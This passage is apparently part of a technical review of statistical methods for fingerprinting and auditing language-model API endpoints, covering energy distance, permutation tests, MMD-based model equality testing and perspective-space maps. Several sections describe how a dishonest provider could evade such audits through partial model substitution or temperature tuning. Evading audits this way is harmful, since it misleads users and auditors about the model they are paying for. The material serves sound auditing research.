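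Leshin and colleagues need only the beginning of each response, so they can often limit responses to about 10 tokens. Because some models return an empty response at that limit, it has to differ between endpoints. These differences have little effect on a fingerprint of first tokens, as long as every response contains at least one token.

For models that show their reasoning, Leshin and colleagues remove the reasoning block and take the first token of the answer. Chauvin and colleagues use the first word of the reasoning, if the provider returns it. Their border inputs work only if no earlier random draw influences the token. The first token of the answer depends on all the reasoning before it, so its distribution is an average over many possible reasoning traces. This token is closer to what a user receives, but probably less sensitive to a small change in the weights. The two procedures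 would give different fingerprints for the same endpoint and prompts.

### Four ways to represent a response

Suppose a model gives two responses to the prompt "Should I repot my fern in winter?" Response A is `No, wait until spring.` and response B is `No, **autumn** is better!`, where the asterisks mark bold type.

| Representation | Response A | Response B | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
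| Subword vector of the first token | vector for "No" | vector for "No" | how the response opens | everything after the opening |
| Counts over a closed set (yes, no, other) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | the choice of answer | reasons, wording and form |
| Measured features (words, commas, full stops, exclamation marks, asterisks) | (4, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0, 1, 4) | length, formatting and punctuation | which words occur |
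| Sentence embedding of the whole response | one long vector | a different vector, probably close by | topic, much of the meaning and some style | exact wording, in part |

The first two representations treat the responses as identical, even though they recommend repotting the fern at different times of year. The measured features separate the responses by their punctuation and formatting, but they would not change if response B recommended "winter" instead of "autumn". A sentence embedding reflects both the advice and, to some degree, the formatting, but it mixes them across all its coordinates, so the observer can't tell from the vector which of them changed.

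Counts and first-token vectors treat related answers differently. If a model switches from "No" to "Nope", a table that counts each word separately shows a complete change, just as it would for a switch to "Yes". A subword embedding usually places tokens with similar uses near each other, so "No" and "Nope" may be close together. "Yes" and "No" may also be close, because opposites often occur in the same contexts. The distance between two answers therefore does not show how much a change matters to the user. Some tests avoid embeddings and compare the strings of characters, as Gao and colleagues do.

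### Only the first token

Leshin and colleagues' system uses the first representation in the table. It embeds only the first token of each response, using a fixed subword embedding. Only the conference version of their paper includes this detail. The preprint describes the responses as "embedded as real-valued vectors", which a reader could easily take to mean whole responses. The conference version does not name the embedding, so another group could not reproduce the vectors exactly.

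Using only the first token of each response makes fingerprints cheap and fast, because the endpoint produces only a few tokens per request and the observer has no long texts to embed. It also avoids a source of noise in whole responses, where differences accumulate from token to token even when the model is unchanged. If the model answers directly, the prompt and settings fix a single distribution from which the first token is drawn.

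A first-token vector contains no direct information about the rest of the response. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, all 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". All 1,000 first-token vectors would have been identical. That would have helped here, because the differences came from server load. But the vectors would also have been identical if a provider had changed the model so that it gave a wrong birthplace after the same opening.

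A change in weights or software usually affects many probabilities at once, often including the first token's. Leshin and colleagues' controlled tests support this, since their monitor flagged changes of model family, version, serving software and quantization at the next fingerprint. However, they present the monitor as a response to the risk that formatting, tone or tool use will drift, and the first token doesn't measure any of these directly. An alert is therefore stronger evidence that how responses begin has changed than a lack of alerts is that the full answers have stayed the same.

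### What separates one model's text from another's

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* compared several representations of whole responses on the same data. It collected one response to each of 799 prompts from 19 models, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In the main experiment, a classifier predicted which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a response. Responses to the same prompt were kept together in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not rely on memorised answers to particular prompts.

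The experiment used four kinds of evidence:

- 25 behavioural features, such as length, headings, lists, punctuation and repeated phrases.
- Stylometric features, which cover vocabulary, function words and sequences of parts of speech.
- Lexical features, which weight words and short character sequences by how often they occur in a response and how rare they are elsewhere.
- An embedding of the whole response from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

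The classifier was also applied to altered texts. One alteration removed formatting, punctuation, capitalization and words from both ends of the response. In another, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the response. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 12.5%.

| Representation | Original text | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 52.4 | 25.6 | 48.1 | 23.1 |
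| Stylometric | 60.7 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Lexical | 80.1 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 53.9 |
| Embedding | 66.0 | 50.9 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| All four combined | 81.4 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 55.9 |

Word choice identifies a model better than the embedding does, which makes sense because an embedding that places paraphrases close together has to ignore some of the wording. The embedding still captures more than meaning, since its accuracy fell by 15 points when only surface cues disappeared. OpenAI's embedding model separated the sources better than the open-source models tested, so the paper uses it. The paper does not name the other models or give their scores, so the size of OpenAI's advantage is unknown.

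Accuracy also depends on which part of the response is used. For texts with both alterations, 50 words from the end of a response gave an accuracy of about 27%, compared with 22% for 50 words from the beginning or middle. The end was the most informative part at every length tested, and a low token cap would cut it off.

Closely related models are much harder to separate. Between the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the embedding reached 55.4%, where guessing would score 50%. These scores are for single responses, but a fingerprint contains hundreds. If a classifier were right about 55% of responses and its errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time over 101 responses and about 98% over 401.

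### Subtracting the average for each prompt

A response about ferns lies near other responses about ferns, whichever model wrote it. Much of the variation between embeddings thus comes from the prompts. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* removes this shared part by subtracting the average over all $K$ candidate models. If $e_{p,m}$ is the embedding of model $m$'s response to prompt $p$, the centred vector is

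$$e'_{p,m} = e_{p,m} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{p,k}.$$

Suppose two candidate models' responses are embedded in two coordinates. On the fern prompt, the responses lie at (10, 2) and (10, 0), and on a prompt about taxes, they lie at (−6, 5) and (−6, 3). The first model is two units higher on the second coordinate for both prompts, but no single cut-off on that coordinate separates the models, because the second model's 3 is above the first model's 2. The averages for the two prompts are (10, 1) and (−6, 4). Subtracting each prompt's average from its responses puts the first model at (0, 1) and the second at (0, −1) on both prompts.

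On the original texts, centring raised the embedding's accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%, higher than that of all four kinds of evidence combined. The gain was larger on a set of prompts from a source absent from the classifier's training data, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 74.9%. That set included tasks that leave a model little freedom. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 48.8% on rewriting a given passage, and from 26.3% to 53.1% on combining several source notes.

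One of the paper's main claims, that semantic representations are the most robust across languages, also depends largely on centring. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on another, the plain embedding averaged 30.6% on the original texts, barely above the 29.7% for the behavioural features, while the centred embedding averaged 53.0%.

The paper uses centring only as a diagnostic, because it requires a response from every candidate model to the same prompt. Someone who finds a text of unknown origin usually has neither the prompt nor the other responses. An observer with a fixed prompt set can take the averages from the candidates' stored fingerprints, but has to keep those averages fixed, because otherwise adding a candidate to the collection would change every vector.

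Centring makes no difference to detecting change if the observer compares two fingerprints one prompt at a time by ordinary distances. Subtracting the same vector $c$ from both responses does not change the distance between them, since $\lVert (x-c)-(y-c)\rVert = \lVert x-y\rVert$. But subtracting each fingerprint's own average would be a mistake, because it would erase any shift between the two averages.

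### Freezing the embedding

The embedding $g$ is part of a fingerprint's definition, so a different $g$ gives a different fingerprint even if every response stays the same. For example, the distance between the fern responses is 0 with the first-token vector and $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ with the five measured features.

The four asterisks account for 16 of the 18 squared units in that second distance. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* rescales its measured features and embeddings, using averages and spreads from the training data, to stop one feature from dominating. Scaling constants like these are part of $g$, and so are steps that alter the text before embedding.

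Results can depend on the embedding model and on whether stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") are included. In their main analysis, Dalla Pria and colleagues found that GPT-5's average answers to five rewordings of a question were more alike than its individual answers to one wording. They repeated the analysis with four embedding models, each with and without stop words, and the direction of the difference held in most combinations but not all. Averaging also accounts for part of the difference, because the average of 30 responses has much less random variation than a single response.

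An observer who changes the embedding model halfway through a monitoring period may mistake the switch for a change at the endpoint. The same mistake could happen if a company hosts the embedding model and updates it without the observer knowing. Using a local copy of an open embedding model avoids this risk. The record of a fingerprint should include the exact version of the embedding model, the rules for cutting and cleaning the text, and any scaling constants. An observer who also keeps the original responses can safely change the embedding model later by embedding all the old responses again, including those from models that providers have withdrawn.

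## Measuring the difference between two fingerprints

Two fingerprints of an unchanged endpoint rarely match exactly, because the responses are random draws. The observer therefore has to measure how far apart the fingerprints are and judge whether chance alone could produce a distance that large. Leshin and colleagues use energy distance for the measurement and a permutation test for the judgment.

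### Energy distance

For a single prompt, let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent responses from the distribution behind the older fingerprint, written as vectors. Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be two independent responses from the distribution behind the newer one. The energy distance is

$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The formula doubles the average distance between an older and a newer response, then subtracts the average distance between two older responses and the average distance between two newer ones. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal and $D$ is zero. If the distributions of the vectors differ, $D$ is positive, provided the average distances are finite. However, if the embedding gives two texts the same vector, a switch from one to the other leaves $D$ at zero.

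Squaring the distances would lose much of this sensitivity, because the formula would reduce to $2\lVert \mathbb{E}X-\mathbb{E}Y\rVert^2$, which compares only the means. In the earlier fruit example, the word counts changed from 1, 1 and 4 to 2, 2 and 2, but the average stayed at 2. The energy distance between those samples is $8/3 - 4/3 - 0 = 4/3$, so it detects the change.

With $r$ responses per prompt in each fingerprint, the observer estimates the distance for prompt $j$ as

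$$\hat D_j = \frac{2}{r^2}\sum_{k,l}\lVert x_{jk}-y_{jl}\rVert - \frac{1}{r(r-1)}\sum_{k\neq k'}\lVert x_{jk}-x_{jk'}\rVert - \frac{1}{r(r-1)}\sum_{k\neq k'}\lVert y_{jk}-y_{jk'}\rVert$$

and adds up the results for all $m$ prompts. The condition $k \neq k'$ leaves out self-pairs, in which a response meets itself at a distance of zero. Including them would make the averages within each fingerprint too small and the estimate too large.

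Without self-pairs, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true distance on average. It can therefore be negative. When the true distance is zero, the estimates must average zero, so negative estimates must offset any positive ones. Leshin and colleagues note this in their comparison of providers serving the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025, where the distance between a provider and itself could come out slightly negative.

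Suppose a prompt asks a yes/no question, and the observer codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The older fingerprint contains 8 "yes" answers out of 10, and the newer one contains 5 out of 10. The distance between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree.

- Between the fingerprints, $8\times5 + 2\times5 = 50$ of the 100 pairs differ, an average distance of 0.5.
- Within the older fingerprint, 32 of the 100 ordered pairs differ. Leaving out the 10 self-pairs raises the average from 0.32 to 0.356.
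- Within the newer fingerprint, 50 of the 100 ordered pairs differ, and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.556.

The estimate is $1 - 0.32 - 0.5 = 0.18$ with self-pairs and $1 - 0.356 - 0.556 \approx 0.089$ without them, so about half of the larger figure comes from comparing answers with themselves. For yes/no answers, the estimate with self-pairs always equals $2(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two shares of "yes". Here that is $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$.

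### The permutation test

An estimate of 0.089 means little until the observer knows what an unchanged endpoint would produce. If the endpoint has not changed, the labels "older" and "newer" on the answers to a prompt are arbitrary, and exchanging them should make no systematic difference. Leshin and colleagues' test uses this as follows:

1. The observer computes the sum of the estimated distances over all prompts.
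2. For each prompt separately, a program pools the vectors from both fingerprints and deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. The program computes the same sum for the reshuffled groups.
4. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of reshuffled sums at least as large as the original.

A small p-value means that random relabelling rarely produces a difference as large as the observed one. If none of the 1,000 reshuffles produces one, the p-value comes out as exactly zero, which overstates the evidence. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding one to both the number of reshuffles that reach the observed difference and the total number of reshuffles, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/1,001.

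In the yes/no example, 13 of the 20 pooled answers are "yes". There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20, few enough to count them all instead of sampling.

| "Yes" answers in the two groups | Share of reshuffles | Estimate without self-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 65.0% | −0.080 |
| 8 and 5 | 29.3% | 0.089 |
| 9 and 4 | 5.4% | 0.427 |
| 10 and 3 | 0.3% | 0.933 |

The last three rows are at least as uneven as the observed split and add up to 35%, so the p-value is about 0.35. A difference of 8 against 5 is ordinary for an unchanged endpoint. If the fingerprints instead held 80 and 50 "yes" answers out of 100 each, the estimate with self-pairs would still be 0.18, but the p-value would be below 0.0001.

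Weak evidence from several prompts also adds up. If ten prompts each gave 8 against 5, no single prompt would be convincing, but the p-value for the sum would be about 0.05.

Answers to different prompts are not interchangeable, so the observer has to reshuffle them within each prompt. Suppose each fingerprint has ten answers to each of ten yes/no questions. The endpoint always answers "yes" to five questions and "no" to four, but its answers to the tenth, "Is Paris in Spain?", change from ten "no" to five "no" and five "yes". Reshuffling within each prompt leaves the nine steady questions unchanged and gives a p-value of about 0.03. Reshuffling all 200 answers together would mix "yes" and "no" answers within the steady questions. The resulting chance differences would add up over the questions and hide the real change, raising the p-value to roughly 0.15.

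Gao and colleagues draw prompts at random as well as responses, and their permutation procedure instead moves whole prompt-response pairs between the two samples. The number of responses per prompt can then vary between reshuffles, as it does in their original sampling. Each response keeps its prompt, so the procedure avoids the mistake in the Paris example.

Their main experiments used another method, which repeatedly draws two fresh samples from the reference model and records the distances between them. This requires many responses from the reference model, which are easy to get with a local copy of the weights but impossible to get once the provider has withdrawn the model. In a smaller check, the permutation procedure had similar power (the probability of detecting a real difference).

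Neither method corrects for the dependence between responses that routing and server load can cause. Repeated testing increases the number of false alarms and needs a separate correction.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which starts from similarity where energy distance starts from distance. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a function that scores the similarity of two responses, and it has to be equivalent to describing each response by a list of features and taking the inner product of the two lists. The squared MMD is

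$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

This equals the squared distance between the two distributions' average features. (Gao and colleagues use the name MMD for this squared quantity.) With the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \lVert x\rVert + \lVert y\rVert - \lVert x-y\rVert,$$

the terms in $\lVert x\rVert$ and $\lVert y\rVert$ cancel and the squared MMD becomes the energy distance. The two measures therefore belong to the same family. Leshin and colleagues chose energy distance because it is easy to interpret and has no parameters to set, whereas a common alternative for vectors, the Gaussian kernel, needs a width.

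With some kernels, the MMD can be zero even when two distributions differ. *AgentProv* (2026), which audits providers through the tools that a model chooses to call, notes that this cannot happen if the kernel is "characteristic". Its kernel equals 1 when two observations come from the same prompt template and show the same choice, and 0 otherwise. This kernel is characteristic because the list of possible choices is finite, so with enough samples it can detect any difference in how often a model makes each choice. On the yes/no example it gives $0.68 + 0.5 - 2\times0.5 = 0.18$, the same as the energy distance.

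For longer texts, Gao and colleagues compared three string kernels, all of which score only pairs of responses to the same prompt:

- The one-hot kernel scores 1 for two identical responses and 0 for any others.
- The all-substrings kernel counts every sequence of tokens that the two responses share.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both responses have the same token.

Given enough samples, the one-hot and all-substrings kernels can detect any difference in distribution, but the Hamming kernel misses differences that don't change how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "hot tea" or "cold milk" with equal probability, and another answers "hot milk" or "cold tea" with equal probability. The models never give the same answer, yet the MMD with the Hamming kernel is zero because both models use each word equally often in each position.

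The Hamming kernel performed best in practice despite this blind spot. The one-hot kernel counts only exact matches, and two 50-token responses are almost never identical. Its guarantee holds for unlimited samples but is of little use with ten samples per prompt. In one comparison on encyclopedia prompts in five languages, the one-hot kernel detected 4-bit quantization in 5% of trials, while the Hamming kernel detected it in 93%.

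The Hamming kernel is presumably less suited to changes that shift the position of tokens. If a model starts putting "Well," before otherwise unchanged answers, every later token shifts, and the kernel scores the old and new texts as almost entirely different. This makes the change easy to detect but exaggerates its importance.

### Model equality testing

In the main simulations of their 2024 study, Gao and colleagues gave each model 25 prompts, each containing a 100-character Wikipedia excerpt in one of five languages and an instruction to continue the paragraph. They capped completions at 50 tokens and sampled at temperature 1. They compared the full-precision model, which served as the reference, with versions of it that had a watermark or lower-precision weights. They repeated the experiment with ten different sets of prompts and set the false alarm rate at 5%.

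At an average of ten samples per prompt, or 250 responses from each side, the test with the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4%. The median covers a wide range, as these figures for some of the models show:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
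| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

With a false alarm rate of 5%, a power of 6% or 8% means the test detected almost nothing. The test was also weak at detecting fp16, a 16-bit format that differs only slightly from the 32-bit reference. Its power against fp16 rose slowly with more samples, while some tests that did worse elsewhere eventually reached full power.

Other changes were easier to detect. Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples was detected more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 was detected in at least 97% of trials.

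To compare different models, Gao and colleagues switched from tokens to characters, because the models' tokens may not correspond. This made the test less able to detect quantization and watermarks, but for nearly every model swap, it still detected the change in every trial. The exceptions were swaps within the Llama family, where power was as low as 53% when Llama-3.1 8B replaced the 70B version.

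Their audit of 31 commercial endpoints covered four Llama models and nine companies. Because a provider could reasonably use 16-bit weights, an endpoint failed only if its responses differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit model. Eleven failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. They disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

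Passing the audit was weak evidence that a model's weights were unmodified. When the researchers ran 8-bit versions of the two smaller Llama models through the full audit, it flagged 0% of trials for one and 12% for the other, although it flagged the 4-bit versions every time. The 11 failures are more informative, but they show only that the outputs differed, not why. The template that surrounds the user's message can also change the output. The usual Llama-3.1 template contains the current date, which the providers' versions apparently left out, so the researchers had to use a different template locally to avoid introducing a difference themselves.

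### How the test has held up

Later studies have shown that the result depends heavily on the model and the kind of change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) re-ran model equality testing with the Hamming kernel on quantized models and found that power for the smaller models was below 20%, and usually close to 5%. Gao and colleagues report equally low power for the 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma, so the two studies disagree less than Gao and colleagues' headline figure of 77.4% suggests. The later study also found that running a model in different software can lead to false results.

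Both studies concern endpoints that change every response. A provider could instead send only some requests to a cheaper model, and this is much harder to detect. If a substitute answers a share $\rho$ of the requests, the average features move only a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the substitute's, and squaring gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{partial}} = \rho^2 \times \mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{full}}.$$

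Energy distance shrinks by the same factor. If the genuine model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the substitute 50%, the distance between them is 0.18. If the substitute supplies only one answer in ten, the overall "yes" rate is 77% and the distance from the genuine model is 0.0018, a hundredth as large. In its re-test, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that power fell to about the false alarm rate when the substitute supplied 20% of the responses.

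Another difficulty is that honest providers run the same model in many ways (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *API-TAIL*). They choose different temperatures and cut-offs, penalise repetition, or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. To avoid accusing them, an auditor has to test against a composite null hypothesis, which is a set of acceptable configurations instead of a single reference. Gao and colleagues used two configurations, while Mei and colleagues used 16 to 19 and raised the alarm threshold until at most 5% of audits under each configuration would fail.

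With that threshold, model equality testing had no power to detect a substitute answering 10% of 200 short requests. In a separate check with ten responses per prompt, it still had none when the substitute answered 25%. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the test almost always detects a changed temperature. If different temperatures count as legitimate, the threshold must be very high, and a partial substitution changes the outputs too little to reach that threshold. Mei and colleagues adapted the older test themselves and were presenting a competitor to it, but this explanation does not depend on either fact.

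Their own method requires the weights of the advertised model. It measures how surprising each response is under that model, fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for the provider's settings, and counts the responses that remain highly surprising. At 200 requests, its power to detect 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings tested, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. But its power on long responses never exceeded 7% when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

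Other methods also use the weights to get more information from each response. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one response per prompt from the endpoint and ranks it among many responses from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks indicates a difference. In Mei and colleagues' comparison, this test was no better than model equality testing at detecting partial substitution.

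*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) synchronises the random seed with the provider. A trusted copy of the model then reproduces over 98% of the tokens exactly, and the remaining disagreements reveal 4-bit quantization within about 300 tokens. If the provider doesn't cooperate on the seed, the method works only at temperature 0, and a dishonest provider could evade it by serving the genuine model only at that setting.

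Karvonen and colleagues also argue that a provider can fool statistical comparisons of outputs by tuning the temperature. But they tested this only against a detector based on the average surprise of the tokens. Matching one average is easier than matching a distribution across many prompts, so the attack might not work against energy distance or MMD.

Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models, so comparing samples remains their main option. Comparing an endpoint with its own past avoids part of the problem that Mei and colleagues describe, because the older fingerprint already reflects the provider's usual settings.

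### Significance and size

A p-value does not measure how large a change is. In the yes/no example, the estimate with self-pairs was 0.18 for both sample sizes, but the p-value fell from 0.35 to below 0.0001. With 100,000 answers in each fingerprint, even a change from 50% to 51% "yes" would give a p-value below 0.0001, although the distance would be only 0.0002. An observer who collects enough answers can find almost any change statistically significant, including changes that no user would notice.

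The distance itself is a better guide to the size of the difference, but it is not proportional to the gap between the two rates. On a yes/no prompt, doubling that gap quadruples the energy distance. The total variation distance, which Chauvin and colleagues use, only doubles, and would be 0.3 in the example. Energy distance also depends on the units of the embedding. Multiplying every coordinate by ten makes the distance ten times larger and leaves the p-value unchanged, so distances from different embeddings are not comparable.

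Distances between models known to differ can provide a scale for judging other distances. Gao and colleagues estimated the distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the reference weights at 0.03. By the same measure, the reference model was 0.03 from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.04 from Phi-3 mini. Perplexity's version was therefore about as far from the original as a different company's model was, which a statistically significant result alone would not show.

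Leshin and colleagues compare providers with one another instead. They measure how far each provider's responses are from the pooled responses of all the others serving the same model, then divide by the median of these distances. A provider with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the median provider. This method doesn't require the official weights, but the ratio would stay the same if every provider's distance grew by the same factor. A provider can also stand out because it is the only one serving the model correctly.

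A large distance also does not mean worse answers. On 20 programming problems, Gao and colleagues compared the distance between versions of a model with the difference in their accuracy. The correlation was moderate, with an $R^2$ of 0.392. Some endpoints that differed from the reference were more accurate than it. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B and a 4-bit version both solved almost nothing, but they were far apart because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Gao and colleagues suggest reading the responses when the distance is large.

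The distances for individual prompts show which outputs to read first. A total of 0.18 could come from one prompt on which the rate of "yes" fell from 80% to 50%, or from ten prompts on which it fell by about 9.5 percentage points each. The first might be a new refusal on one topic, while the second looks more like a general change in the model or its settings.

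## Placing many models on one map

The methods so far compare two fingerprints at a time. A collection of 50 models contains 1,225 pairs, too many distances to read one by one. Perspective space, the map introduced earlier, uses these distances to represent each model as a single point. The observer can then analyse the points like any other numerical data, for instance to estimate a property of one model from its neighbours.

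### From responses to coordinates

Suppose an observer has fingerprints of $n$ models, all with the same $m$ prompts, $r$ samples per prompt and embedding. Let $x_{ijk}$ be the vector for model $i$'s $k$-th response to prompt $j$. The observer builds the map in four steps:

1. Average the $r$ vectors for each model and prompt, which gives $\bar x_{ij} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_k x_{ijk}$.
2. Stack each model's averages as the rows of a matrix $\bar X_i$ with $m$ rows and $p$ columns.
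3. Calculate the distance between every pair of matrices, $D_{ii'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\lVert \bar X_i - \bar X_{i'}\rVert_F$. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
4. Apply multidimensional scaling, which looks for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions whose distances match the calculated ones as closely as possible.

As a toy example, suppose the embedding is the number of words in a response, and three models give these average lengths on four prompts.

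| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 9 | 9 |

A and B differ by 3 on every prompt, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{4\times 3^2}/\sqrt4 = 3$. The distance from B to C is 4 and from A to C is 5, so the models form a right-angled triangle on a two-dimensional map. The map has no fixed orientation, because turning or mirroring the triangle leaves the distances unchanged.

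The papers scale the distance differently. Helm and colleagues, Acharyya and colleagues, and *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) divide by $m$. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* divides by $\sqrt m$, and *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) does not divide. For a fixed list of prompts, the choice changes only the size of the map, but it matters when comparing maps built from different numbers of prompts. With 400 prompts that follow the same pattern, the distance between A and B would still be 3 after dividing by $\sqrt m$, but 0.15 after dividing by $m$ and 60 without dividing.

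Classical multidimensional scaling, the version in most of these papers, finds the coordinates from the matrix

$$B = -\tfrac12\, H D^{\circ 2} H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $D^{\circ 2}$ contains the squared distances and the two multiplications by $H$ subtract the row and column averages. The coordinates are the eigenvectors of $B$ with the $d$ largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For distances between averages, the result is the same as a principal component analysis of the stacked matrices, so the first coordinate follows the direction in which the models differ most.

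Too few dimensions distort the map. On a one-dimensional map of the three models, A and C stay almost 5 apart, but the distance from A to B shrinks from 3 to about 1.5. Acharyya and colleagues point out that the positions may need more data to settle when $d$ is larger, but may settle quickly on a poor approximation when it is smaller. Helm and colleagues choose $d$ from the data by looking for the point after which more dimensions add little.

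### What the theorems guarantee

The observer sees only a sample of responses, so the averages contain random error, which pushes points apart. If $\gamma$ is the variance of one model's embedded responses, averaged over the prompts, two sets of responses from that model have an average squared distance of $2\gamma/r$, although the true distance is zero.

Acharyya and colleagues prove that the problem disappears with enough samples, because the distances on the estimated map approach those on the map built from the true averages as $r$ grows. The result also holds when the numbers of prompts and models grow, provided each model's average variance $\gamma$ becomes small compared with $r$. Real models meet this condition because their responses have a maximum length, which bounds the variance. The guarantee covers only the distances between points, so the coordinates may still rotate, flip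 or shift.

The choice of scaling matters when the list of prompts grows. If the embedding's vectors have a maximum length, distances divided by $m$ shrink to zero as the observer adds prompts, and all the models converge on one point. The theorem still holds but gives little information about how the models differ. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ instead avoids this, and the same condition on the variance is still sufficient.

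Helm and colleagues extend the result to prediction. They consider a classifier trained on the estimated positions to predict which models have some property. As $m$ and $r$ grow, its error rate approaches the rate it would have with the true positions. If a classifier trained on the true positions would approach the best possible error rate as the number of labelled models grows, so would one trained on the estimated positions. These results concern large samples, while *Concentration bounds* gives a bound on the error for a finite number of responses.

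These results do not show how much information about a model the map preserves. Helm and colleagues state that their theorems do not measure how much worse the best prediction from the map is than the best prediction from the models' full behaviour. A property might not affect the average responses to the chosen prompts, in which case sampling more responses to those prompts would not reveal it.

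### What averaging loses

Suppose one model always answers 5 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, and another answers 1 or 9 equally often. If the embedding is the number itself, both averages are 5 and the two models lie at the same point. More samples only bring both estimates closer to 5. The energy distance, by contrast, is

$$2\times 4 - 0 - 4 = 4.$$

Every answer from the first model is 4 away from every answer from the second. Two answers from the first model never differ. Two answers from the second differ by 8 half the time and otherwise don't differ, so the average difference is 4.

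How much information averaging loses depends on the embedding. If the one-word answers 1, 5 and 9 each have their own coordinate, the average records exactly how often a model gives each answer. A model that always answers 5 has the average (0, 1, 0), and one that answers 1 and 9 equally often has the average (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the map separates them. Averaging sentence embeddings may not preserve how often each answer occurs, so a model that always gives moderate advice could end up near one that alternates between two extremes.

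Helm and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using a distance between whole distributions instead. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* builds a map this way. With energy distance, the squared distance between two models is the average of their energy distances over the prompts, which puts the two number-choosing models $\sqrt4 = 2$ apart. A map with enough dimensions can always reproduce these distances exactly. But the paper's experiments use temperature 0 and treat each response as fixed. The energy distance between two fixed responses $x$ and $y$ is $2\lVert x-y\rVert$, so the experiments do not test whether information about spread improves predictions.

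### Changing the prompts or the other models

A point's position has meaning only within its own map. In the word-count example, A and C are the pair furthest apart. If the observer had used only prompts 3 and 4, A and C would be the closest pair, at a distance of 1. A different embedding could rearrange the models just as much.

The distance between two models on a map can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose the observer adds a model D that writes 40 words in response to every prompt. On a map with enough dimensions, the distances among A, B and C stay the same. But on a one-dimensional map, the axis turns towards D because D now accounts for most of the variation, and the distance between B and C falls from about 3.5 to less than 0.2.

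To add a model, the observer sends it the same prompts and embeds its responses in the same way, without querying the existing models again. The observer can then recalculate the whole map, which may move or rotate the old points. Rotating the new map to match the old one as closely as possible makes the two maps easier to compare, but it cannot undo a change like the one between B and C.

An out-of-sample method instead leaves the old points in place and calculates a position only for the new model. This takes less computation for a large collection but causes what Helm and colleagues call a slight loss of quality. The loss is larger when the new model differs from the old ones in a way that they don't differ from one another. Suppose model E averages 18, 8, 13 and 13 words on the four prompts. Its distance from B is about 3.5, but projecting E onto the two-dimensional map of A, B and C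 would put it exactly on top of B. An observer who keeps the old points fixed should therefore also check the new model's original distances from the old models.

### Predicting properties from the map

Helm and colleagues tested the method in three experiments. In the first, they created 550 "models" from one Llama 2 model by giving each version a different sentence to go before every prompt. Half the sentences described R. A. Fisher's achievements in statistics, and half described his support for eugenics. They aimed to predict how often each version would answer "yes" to "Was RA Fisher great?", based on 100 valid answers per version.

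The researchers built the map from one response to each of up to 100 other questions about Fisher. Its first dimension clearly separated the two kinds of sentence. They predicted a version's rate of "yes" from the known rate of its nearest neighbour on the map. The error fell as they added prompts and models, but extra models helped little when there were few prompts. This is an easy case, because all 550 versions had identical weights, and each version's sentence about Fisher preceded both the mapping questions and the question to be predicted.

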